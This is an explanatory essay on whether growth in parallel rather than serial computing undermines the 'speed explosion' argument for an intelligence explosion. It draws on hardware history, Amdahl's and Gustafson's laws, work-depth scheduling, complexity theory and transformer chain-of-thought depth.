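# Serial speed, parallel hardware and the argument for an intelligence explosion

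## What is serial speed, and why does it matter to the idea of an intelligence explosion?

Serial speed is how quickly a computer can carry out steps that each need the result of the one before. A computer runs a program as a long series of small operations, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Engineers can increase the number of operations it completes per second by shortening each one, so that the next starts sooner, or by adding circuits that carry out many operations at the same time, which is called parallel hardware.

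Serial speed matters to a decades-old argument that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the work of the people who design computers and AI, each improvement will speed up the next, and progress will accelerate sharply. One version depends on faster computers making each artificial designer think faster. Since the mid-2000s, however, most of the growth in computing has come from parallel hardware, and it is not obvious that adding more circuits side by side has the same effect on a designer as making circuits faster.

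### Latency, throughput, work and depth

Suppose a loaf of bread takes four hours to make. Those four hours are its latency, the time from the start of a task to its result. Throughput is the amount of work finished in a given time. A bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens produces ten loaves every four hours, which is ten times the throughput of a lone baker. A customer who orders one loaf still waits four hours, because the dough must rise before it can be baked. Now suppose that faster yeast and a faster oven cut the whole process to 24 minutes. A lone baker could then also make ten loaves in four hours, one after another, but the first customer would wait only 24 minutes.

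Computer scientists describe a computation by its work and its depth. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions of work, which one processor would do in turn. With 512 processors, each can add one pair, which leaves 512 partial sums. Then 256 processors add those in pairs, and so on until a single total remains after ten rounds, so this method has a depth of ten.

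A different job has the same amount of work but a very different depth. It starts with one number and applies a formula that scrambles the digits, then applies the formula to each new result, for a total of 1,023 applications. Unless somebody finds a shortcut through the formula, the depth is also 1,023, because each step needs the result of the previous one, and 511 of the 512 processors would be idle. Problems like this, whose depth stays large even with a large but feasible number of processors, are called inherently serial.

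### One fast processor and many slow ones

A processor that is k times faster than another can imitate k of the slower ones by switching among their programs. It performs the first step of each program in turn, finishing all k steps in the time a slow processor would take to perform one, and then starts on the second steps. It can do this without losing any speed if it has enough memory to hold k half-finished computations and enough memory bandwidth (the amount of data that can move per second between memory and processor) to keep switching among them.

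Many slow processors cannot always imitate one fast processor. Suppose a slow processor takes a microsecond per step and a fast one takes a hundredth of that. On a chain of a million steps, each dependent on the one before, the slow processor needs one second and the fast one needs ten milliseconds. A hundred slow processors match the fast one in operations per second, but they still need one second to finish this chain. A single figure for "computing power" therefore leaves out serial speed, which matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

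Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a version of the same result. Psounis, Molinero-Fernández and colleagues (2005) recall that in the textbook case, where jobs arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, one fast server has a lower average response time than two or more equally fast servers with the same combined speed. If a job arrives every two minutes on average and the fast server needs one minute for an average job, the standard formulas give an average time from arrival to completion of two minutes with that server and two minutes forty seconds with two half-speed servers. The two-server system is slower because one of its servers is idle whenever only one job is present.

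Queues with high-priority and low-priority customers can be an exception. *How many servers are best in a dual-priority system?*, a 2006 article, reports that several slow servers are often preferable in such queues. But the advantage comes from the rule about whom to serve next. A fast server that could switch between jobs at any point without losing time could copy the slow servers' schedule step by step and do no worse.

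### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the next step in *The Singularity* (2010). If a machine can design a machine more intelligent than itself, its successor can do so too. If each machine uses this ability, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

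This reasoning doesn't require high serial speed. Good himself thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine "will need to be ultraparallel", even though he put the pulse rate of computers at perhaps a million times that of the brain (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

"Far surpass" can mean several things, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5: Forms of Superintelligence* summarises the three forms he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is strongest at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot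 manage in practice, much as humans do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be quicker. Bostrom holds that these forms differ in what they can do directly, but that any of them could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same.

The guide's notes apply the asymmetry between fast and slow processors to minds. A collective needs a task that can be divided, has more communication overhead, and cannot produce a single item as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. For example, a person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The notes tentatively conclude that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. One possible counterexample is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and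 approaches, but according to the notes, a single fast system could try varied approaches at different times.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as independent: a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. He accordingly distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers run faster designers of still faster computers. Either could happen without the other. He quotes a compact statement of the speed explosion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, from the essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996, revised 2001). Set out premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

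1. Computing speed doubles at a regular interval, say every two years.
2. Each doubling takes a fixed amount of work by the designers, so its timing depends on how fast they work and not on the calendar.
3. AI systems reach human level at designing processors, and they take over the job.
4. The AI designers run on the processors they design, and each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of their thinking.
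5. The pattern continues through many generations of hardware.

Yudkowsky measures the designers' work in subjective years. A subjective year is the amount of thinking a mind at human speed does in a year, so an AI running at twice human speed does two subjective years of thinking in each calendar year. If every doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before.

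| Speed of the designers | Calendar time to the next doubling | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 times | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 8 times | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 16 times | 1.5 months | 3.875 years |

The total is a geometric series: 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4. However many doublings take place, they all finish within four years. After n of them, 4 × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ) years have passed, so ten doublings, which make the designers 1,024 times as fast, end about a day and a half before the four years are up. (The table assumes that designers keep their old speed until a new generation is complete. If they benefited from each small improvement as it arrived, the limit would come after about 2.9 years.)

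Chalmers also combines the speed explosion with the intelligence explosion. If each machine can produce, within two subjective years, another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, then after ten generations speed has increased about a thousandfold and the intelligence measure about 2.6-fold. Both pass every finite level within four objective years. Chalmers does not expect them to become infinite, because the laws of physics rule that out. He still thinks the arguments give some reason to believe that speed and intelligence might approach their physical limits, and that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

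### What exactly doubles?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Yudkowsky's lines at greater length than Chalmers does. In the longer version, Yudkowsky first states that computing speeds double every two years, then restates this as every two years of work, and then as every two subjective years of work. The first statement describes a historical trend. The second adds the claim that work causes the trend, and the third adds that an artificial designer's thinking can substitute for a human designer's time.

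In a November 1996 mailing-list post, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky wrote of "computer power" doubling, where the essay has "computing speed". More processors can increase a machine's power, meaning its total operations per second, and so can faster ones. Hutter defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources, which would include an increase that came entirely from parallel hardware. But if a designer's thinking is a chain of dependent steps, only faster steps will reduce the time it takes.

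Within days, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected, pointing out that computer power is not the same as smartness and asking for a more detailed argument that it would double every two subjective years. In the same exchange, Eugene Leitl (1996) denied even the two-year trend, expected a jump once massively parallel machines became mainstream, and complained that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

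Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the mathematics in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) has no term for how fast any one machine thinks. Its variables are c, the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers, Solomonoff writes:

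dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In these equations, spending adds researchers in proportion to how much computing a dollar buys, and the growth rate of computing per dollar, x, is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that a community of constant size would double x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once artificial researchers are as numerous as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth rate of c depends on c², c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

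Solomonoff's main example uses R = 0.1. He guessed that 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would eventually cost $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. The infinity arrives after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it arrives after about four and a half years, and with a tenth of the spending after about 21 and a half. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

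This explosion depends on the number of researchers, and Chalmers calls it a "population explosion" in a footnote. It suits parallel hardware well. Solomonoff described the brain as a very large parallel computer and considered large parallel machines the cheapest way to match its capacity. His equations assume that twice as many researchers produce twice the rate of progress. In an afterthought, he suggested that one large machine might do better than that, because its parts would share information in full detail, while human scientists have to communicate through speech and other narrow channels.

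The speed explosion, by contrast, depends on the premise that the designers' own thinking speeds up with each hardware generation. Suppose each generation still takes two subjective years of design work and still doubles total computing power, but multiplies the designers' thinking speed by a factor f that may be less than 2. The doublings then take 2, 2/f, 2/f² years and so on, which add up to 2f/(f − 1) years if f is greater than 1. The total is Yudkowsky's four years when f = 2, six years when f = 1.5, and 22 years when f = 1.1. If f is exactly 1, because a single designer cannot use the added hardware to think faster, the series has no finite sum and computing power keeps doubling every two years, as it did before. Any acceleration would then have to come from another use of the hardware, such as running more designers at once.

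## Have computers become more parallel instead of faster?

The speed explosion depends on f, the factor by which an artificial designer thinks faster each time total computing power doubles. Hardware history shows how much chains of dependent steps have sped up as computing power has grown, though not how fast such a designer would think. For personal computers before about 2004, f was close to 2, because each chip held a single processor and nearly all of its added power went into running one program faster. Since then, most of the growth has come from parallel hardware, although serial speed has continued to rise somewhat.

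### How smaller transistors made chips faster

A processor keeps time with a clock, an electrical signal that switches on and off billions of times a second in current chips. A simple operation such as an addition takes one or a few clock cycles, so the clock rate limits how quickly a processor can carry out steps that each depend on the one before. For three decades, engineers raised the clock rate largely by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip.

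Smaller transistors switch faster, but faster switching also produces heat. The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly:

power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge the circuits store per volt, and frequency is the clock rate. In 1974, IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together would keep the heat under control. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

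Suppose a new generation of chips reduces each transistor's dimensions and voltage to 0.7 of their old values. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half its former power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4), so the new chip gives off no more heat than the old one, even with twice as many transistors and a faster clock. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, the extra transistors also let a processor complete about 1.4 times as many instructions per cycle, so performance doubled every two or three years.

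Designers raised clock rates more than smaller transistors alone allowed. Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, transistor dimensions shrank about 16-fold, while clock rates rose about 200-fold. Much of the difference came from splitting the handling of each instruction into more, shorter stages, from two in the 80386 to more than 30 in a late Pentium 4. The time to complete an instruction therefore fell by a smaller factor than clock rates rose. Voltage fell only about fourfold, and by 2005 the power used per square millimetre had risen more than 30-fold.

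Voltage couldn't keep falling, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. If voltage stays fixed in the example above, each smaller transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98 times its former power, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off about twice the heat. The designer then has to limit the clock speed or leave part of the chip idle. Voltages began to level off in the early 2000s, and the benefits of Dennard scaling had almost disappeared by 2012.

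Clock rates ran into physical limits in the early 2000s. Intel reached 2 GHz (two billion cycles per second) in August 2001, and the trend at the time pointed to 10 GHz by early 2005. But in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, the programmer Herb Sutter (2004) recounts that the company was still at 3.4 GHz in late 2004 and had just abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip. He blamed heat, power consumption and current leakage.

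### From one core to many

Chip makers turned to putting several complete processors, called cores, on each chip to get more work from the same power. A core with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage, so by the power formula its power use falls roughly with the cube of the clock rate, within limits. Two cores at 80% of the original clock rate use about as much power as one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02), and together they can do 1.6 times as much work. But a single chain of dependent steps takes 25% longer.

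Building one larger core had also become an inefficient use of transistors. According to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, a core's performance rises with the square root of its complexity. Doubling its transistors makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while adding a second core offers up to twice the throughput. Sutter warned that most users wouldn't get that much. Two 3 GHz cores are less useful than one 6 GHz core, because coordinating them takes time and because most programs of the time could use only one.

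Four processors illustrate the change:

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Top clock rate at launch | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 0.74 MHz | 1 |
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 16 MHz | 1 |
| Intel Pentium 4 (Prescott) | 2004 | 125 million | 3.4 GHz | 1 |
| AMD Epyc 7601 | 2017 | 19 billion | 3.2 GHz | 32 |

The clock rate rose about 4,600-fold from the first chip to the third. From the third to the fourth, the number of transistors rose about 150-fold while the clock rate fell slightly. *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (Rupp, 2020) charts the same change across many more processors from 1971 to 2019. In the mid-2000s, clock rates and power level off and the number of cores begins to rise, while transistor counts keep climbing.

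Server chips trade clock rate for more cores. AMD's Epyc 9965, released in 2024, has 192 cores and a top clock rate of 3.7 GHz. Desktop chips are therefore a better guide to the fastest clock available. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, from the same year, can briefly reach 6.2 GHz. That is 1.8 times the Pentium 4's rate 20 years earlier, an increase of about 3% a year.

The shift is even more visible in supercomputers. In *Supercomputer trend data*, Hatfield (2019) shows that the number of cores in the world's top-ranked machine rose from 140 in Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, in the 1990s, to 10.6 million in China's Sunway TaihuLight. A larger budget doesn't buy much serial speed. According to *Dennard scaling*, a page of supercomputing course notes by klust, current technology offers no hope of designing a core much faster than a PC's.

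### Programs kept getting faster, but more slowly

A program's running time depends only partly on clock rate. Single-thread performance is how quickly a processor runs a program written as one sequence of instructions. It is usually measured with a set of test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), SPEC scores improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004. Preshing (2012) similarly recalls in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* that the speed at which processors ran almost any software doubled every 18 to 20 months in the 1980s and 1990s. Growth then slowed to roughly 20% a year, and to a few percent by 2018.

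Serial speed rose more after 2004 than clock rates alone would suggest. Some of the gain came from caches, small stores of data on the chip itself. Sutter estimated that fetching something from main memory often took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from the cache, so a larger cache saves a lot of time. Other gains came from starting several instructions in the same cycle, and from branch prediction, in which the processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts on the next instructions before the branch is decided. Rupp also credits better power management, such as running one core faster while the others are idle.

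These methods have diminishing returns. A modern core may have 60 instructions in progress at once, about 15 of which are decision points. To waste no more than 10% of its work, it must predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time, because 0.993¹⁵ is about 0.9. Few general-purpose programs are that predictable. In tests on an Intel Core i7, an average of 19% of instructions were wasted.

So computers have kept getting faster, but SPEC scores overstate the growth in serial speed. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* attributes most of the recent gains to compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), which began to convert sequential code into parallel operations automatically. Such software improvements raised the score on one SPEC program 18-fold on the same Intel chip design.

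Single-thread performance is also an imperfect measure of strictly serial speed, because it includes whatever parallelism the processor finds inside an apparently sequential program. A processor can start four instructions at once only if none of them needs the result of another. This parallelism doesn't speed up a chain of additions in which each needs the previous result, so the clock rate is a better guide for such a chain. Caches do speed up some chains, such as one in which every step looks up a value in memory. Progress in strictly serial speed since 2004 therefore probably lies between the small rise in clock rates and the larger rise in SPEC scores.

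### Where the growth in AI computing comes from

Computing for AI has grown much faster than any of these measures. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI attributes this to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips.

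The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the record in August 2024 was about 80,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the ten leading machines rises 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rise about 1.6-fold.

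Growth in the number of chips is parallel by definition, and most of the growth per chip is parallel too. The main AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic units. They suit AI because neural networks mostly multiply matrices, and the individual multiplications are largely independent of one another. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that performance on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years, or about 62% growth a year, but memory bandwidth only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

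Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives a longer comparison. In Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, the company's K20X chip of 2012 performs 3.94 trillion operations per second and its B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion, about 5,000 times as many. He attributes the gain to five factors:

- a 32-fold gain from representing numbers with fewer bits
- 12.5-fold from more complex instructions
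- threefold from better manufacturing
- twofold from skipping multiplications by zero
- twofold from a larger chip

Clock rate isn't a separate item in this list. The K20X ran at about 0.73 GHz and the B200 peaks at a little under 2 GHz, a ratio of about 2.7. With that figure, the same total can be divided in another way:

| Source of the gain from K20X to B200 | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Faster clock | 2.7 |
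| More arithmetic per cycle at the same precision | 120 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit numbers | 8 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Total | 5,000 |

The factor of 8 assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations, as it does between the B200's 8-bit and 4-bit modes. Dally's 32 is higher, probably because circuits for short numbers are much smaller and leave room for extra units. The faster clock is the only one of the four that directly speeds up a chain of dependent operations.

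The extra arithmetic per cycle comes partly from instructions that each do more. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 20 times as much energy as a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices spreads this overhead across many operations, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic. NVIDIA added special units for such instructions in 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each of the first units carried out 64 multiplications and additions per cycle, compared with one for an ordinary unit.

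The 5,000-fold figure is generous even as a measure of progress in parallel computing. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, too few for many calculations, and the gain from skipping zeros depends on at least two of every four values being zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to comparisons that mix levels of precision, and calculate that one popular version gives nearly double the rate of progress they find. At their rate for 16-bit numbers, the gain over 12 years would be about 340-fold, which is still more than a hundred times the gain in clock rate.

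### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's 1996 premise that computing speeds double every two years fairly described the processors of the time. By 2013 he had noticed that this was no longer true. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes time as a resource that allows events to happen one after another, and estimates that a processor could run about 10¹⁴ programmable events in sequence in a day. He adds that a 2008 processor could run almost as many, because "the Moore's-like law for serial depth has almost completely broken down".

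The estimate holds up, since a 3 GHz clock completes about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ cycles in a day and even a 6.2 GHz clock would complete only 5.4 × 10¹⁴. His remark was right about clock rates when he made it and has remained nearly right since, but it was too strong as a claim about single-thread performance. SPEC scores were still rising by perhaps 10 to 20% a year, though some of the gain came from hidden parallelism.

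Yudkowsky concluded that faster hardware probably wouldn't be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and thought an AI would rather spread onto existing machines than wait for new chip factories. Comparing the K20X with the B200 supports his conclusion about faster hardware. Computing power doubled about 12.3 times between them, while the clock became 2.7 times as fast, so the clock rate rose about 8% with each doubling. If f were 1.08, and each doubling took two subjective years of design work, all the doublings in the speed explosion would take about 27 years instead of four.

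That calculation assumes that clock rates keep rising as they did between 2012 and 2024, and that a designer's thinking speeds up only with the clock. The second assumption may be too pessimistic because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, better algorithms or more hardware could reduce the number of serial steps a thought requires. The size of that reduction depends on how much of the thinking is inherently serial.

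## Which problems can more processors speed up?

Programmers can use the serial share of a program's running time or, more accurately, its work and depth to estimate how much extra processors will speed it up. It is much harder to tell whether a better program could solve the same problem with less depth. How much faster an artificial designer could think with parallel hardware alone depends on the answer.

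### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In the 1960s, some computer designers wanted to build large machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against this. About 40% of the instructions in production programs managed data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. This work appeared to be sequential. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. So even if everything else took no time, programs would run only five to seven times as fast. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

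His paper contains no equation, but later writers turned the argument into one and named it Amdahl's law. Suppose a program takes one unit of time on one processor, and a fraction s of that time is serial. If N processors share the rest evenly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a program's running time on one processor is serial work, ten processors make the program 6.9 times as fast, 100 make it 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 make it 19.6 times. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the serial part alone still takes a twentieth of the original time.

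Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8% on a 1,024-processor machine. Amdahl's law gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported 1,016 to 1,021. The researchers achieved this by enlarging the problems to fit the machine. Gustafson argued that users with a more powerful computer nearly always do the same, choosing a finer grid or a more detailed model and waiting about as long as before. Serial parts such as loading the program take roughly the same time whatever the problem's size, so almost all the added work is parallel.

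In his version, s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. A single processor would need s + (1 − s)N units of time for the same enlarged job, which gives:

scaled speed-up = N − s(N − 1)

With s = 5% and N = 1,000, Gustafson's law gives a speedup of about 950, while Amdahl's gives 19.6. The results differ because s is the serial share of the running time on one processor in Amdahl's law and on N processors in Gustafson's. A serial part that takes 5% of the time on 1,000 processors would take only about 0.005% on one, because the parallel part would take much longer there. Amdahl's formula with s = 0.005% also gives about 950. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) therefore argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute grew out of misunderstandings.

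The laws still answer different questions. Amdahl's law tells a user how much sooner an existing job will finish, and Gustafson's how much more work will fit into the same time. The speed explosion needs jobs to finish sooner. Designers who use a computer a thousand times as large to examine a thousand times as many chip designs in the same two years may well find a better chip, but they won't find it any earlier. (How much of AI research is serial in Amdahl's sense is the subject of a later section.)

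Even Gustafson's larger problems can add sequential steps as well as parallel work. He lists the number of time steps in a simulation among the things that users increase, and each time step starts from the result of the one before.

### How work and depth limit the running time

Amdahl's law divides a program into a part that is entirely serial and a part that any number of processors can share. Most programs are less tidy, and their work and depth describe them better. If a computation has work W and depth D, and each of p processors performs one operation per step, the number of steps lies between two limits:

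max(W/p, D) ≤ number of steps ≤ W/p + D

The lower limit holds because p processors can perform at most p operations per step, and because no number of processors can finish a chain of D dependent operations in fewer than D steps. The upper limit requires a scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* proves it by sorting the steps into two kinds:

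- In some steps, all p processors are busy. There can be at most W/p of these before the work runs out.
- In the others, at least one processor is idle, so the machine must be performing every operation that is ready. The longest remaining chain therefore gets one operation shorter, which can happen at most D times.

*More Multithreaded algorithms* (Pollett, 2015) credits this theorem to Brent (1974). The upper limit on running time is at most twice the lower limit, so work, depth and the number of processors determine the running time to within a factor of two.

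Suppose two computations each have a trillion operations of work, and each operation takes a nanosecond. One has a depth of a thousand and the other a depth of a billion.

| Processors | Time at a depth of 1,000 | Time at a depth of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 1 to 2 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 1 billion | 1 to 2 microseconds | 1 second |

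For the deep computation, the first thousand processors cut the time from about 17 minutes to two seconds or less. Increasing the number from a thousand to a million saves at most one more second. Halving the time per operation would halve every entry in the table.

The largest possible speed-up is W/D, which is a billion for the shallow computation and a thousand for the deep one. *Parallel Algorithms* gives a rule of thumb that programs use their processors well if W/D is at least ten times the number of processors. How W/D compares with the number of processors also determines f in the speed explosion, the factor by which a designer thinks faster when computing power doubles. While the designer has far fewer processors than W/D, doubling their number almost doubles its speed, so f is close to 2. Once it has far more than W/D, additional processors add almost no speed, and f is close to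 1 unless each step becomes faster.

These limits apply to an idealised machine, in which every processor can reach any part of the memory directly and scheduling takes no time. Real machines also spend time moving data, so they do worse.

### Long chains sometimes have shortcuts

Depth depends on the method, and another method for the same problem may have much less depth. *Introduction to parallel & distributed algorithms* (Burch, 2009) gives the example of adding two very long numbers. The method children learn works from right to left, and each column needs the carry from the column before it. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers this way takes a chain of 1,000 steps.

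But most columns don't need to wait. If the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more, the column sends a carry to the left whatever arrives from the right. If they add up to 8 or less, it never sends one. If they add up to exactly 9, it sends a carry only if it receives one. Processors can classify all the columns at once. They can then combine neighbouring columns into pairs, each of which is also one of these three types, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds of combining cover the whole number, and about ten more deliver the carries to the columns.

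The shortcut works because a carry has only two possible values, so processors can work out the result of each stretch of the chain for both before they know which applies. In principle, the same trick works for any chain of steps. Different processors take different stretches and calculate the result for every state in which their stretch might begin. The amount of work depends on the number of possible states. If the scrambling formula from the first section works on 20-digit numbers, each stretch could start from any of 10²⁰ numbers, and trying them all would take far longer than following the chain. Processors can shorten such a chain only if the formula has some special feature that allows it.

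### Problems that seem to have no shortcut

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, asks about every possible method instead of one particular method. It treats a problem as feasible if one processor can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists call the class of such problems P. (Strictly, P contains only questions with yes-or-no answers.)

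A problem in P has an efficient parallel solution if the time needed to solve it grows only as a power of log n, where n is the size of the input, using a number of processors that stays below a fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, log n to base 2 is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² steps needs about 400. Problems with such solutions form the class NC, which includes addition and sorting.

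The P-complete problems are the best candidates for inherently serial problems. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be converted into it efficiently in parallel. An efficient parallel method for any P-complete problem would therefore give one for everything in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given its input values. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, such as "and" or "or". The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, since a gate may need the outputs of earlier ones.

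Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, observe that algorithm designers have looked for highly parallel solutions to P-complete problems and failed, which suggests that none of these problems has one. But nobody has proved this. Most theorists believe that P contains problems outside NC, much as they believe that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If they are wrong about NC, every problem in P has a fast parallel solution and none is inherently serial in this sense.

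Even if no P-complete problem is in NC, parallel hardware can still evaluate wide circuits much faster than a single processor. If a circuit has a thousand layers of a million gates each, a million processors can evaluate one layer per step and finish in a thousand steps, while a single processor would need a billion. The theory only rules out a method that evaluates every circuit in something like (log n)² steps. Conversely, a problem in NC may need n³ processors for its fast solution, which is 10¹⁸ for a million items.

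### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this theory to machine learning. They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve it, which is the class known as NC. Problems in P but outside NC are inherently serial. They hypothesize that many important problems in machine learning are inherently serial, so progress on them requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They argue that the field has overlooked this and scaled up parallel computation as though the two were interchangeable.

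Liu and colleagues open with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle of the same size requires a long chain of deductions. They assert this without proving it, and Sudoku is an awkward choice. On boards of unlimited size, it is among the hardest problems in NP, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Liu and colleagues set such problems aside because the total amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than depth. Processors can also split up a search through many possible solutions.

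Several kinds of problem have been proposed as inherently serial. One is predicting a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly change according to the states of their neighbours. Another is simulating physical objects that interact, where each moment depends on the one before. A third is learning by trial and error, because a learner can't know how a strategy turns out without following its consequences step by step. Running thousands of trials at once gives a less noisy estimate, but each trial still takes just as long.

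For mathematical questions, Liu and colleagues argue mostly by analogy. The quantities in a school maths problem form a graph in which some depend on others, and a solver works through the graph in order. This resembles the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. They suggest as a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if its steps appear to form a chain of dependencies. But the steps of column addition also appear to form such a chain, and addition has a fast parallel method.

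There is a better argument for word problems of unlimited length. A teacher could describe any logic circuit in words ("Ann has a coin if Bob or Carol has one") and ask whether the last person has a coin, so a general method for word problems must also solve the circuit value problem. Unless P equals NC, this shows only that some very long, contrived word problems are serial, whereas an ordinary school problem has only a few steps.

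### Why a transformer gains from writing things down

The theory applies more directly to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A given transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs a huge number of operations in parallel, and the results feed into the next layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass is no deeper for longer problems.

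Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, if the precision of the model's arithmetic is limited, such a pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if they may include gates that take a majority vote of their inputs.

In one game, somebody repeatedly rearranges five cups and the player must report the final order. Processors can combine 1,024 rearrangements in pairs in ten rounds, just as they can add up 1,024 numbers, so the game is parallel by the definition above. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the game, since 2,048 rearrangements need eleven. Theorists strongly suspect that no TC⁰ circuit can play the game at every length. If so, a transformer that must answer in one pass will fail once the game is long enough, however well its developers train it.

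Writing a chain of thought removes this limit. The model writes down the order of the cups after the first rearrangement, then applies the second rearrangement to that written order, and continues this way through the rest. Each written token passes through all the layers and then becomes part of the input to the first layer, so the chain of dependent steps grows with the text. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the whole text is already available, so the model processes it in 96 layer-steps. Writing the same text token by token takes 96 × 32,768, or about 3.1 million, layer-steps.

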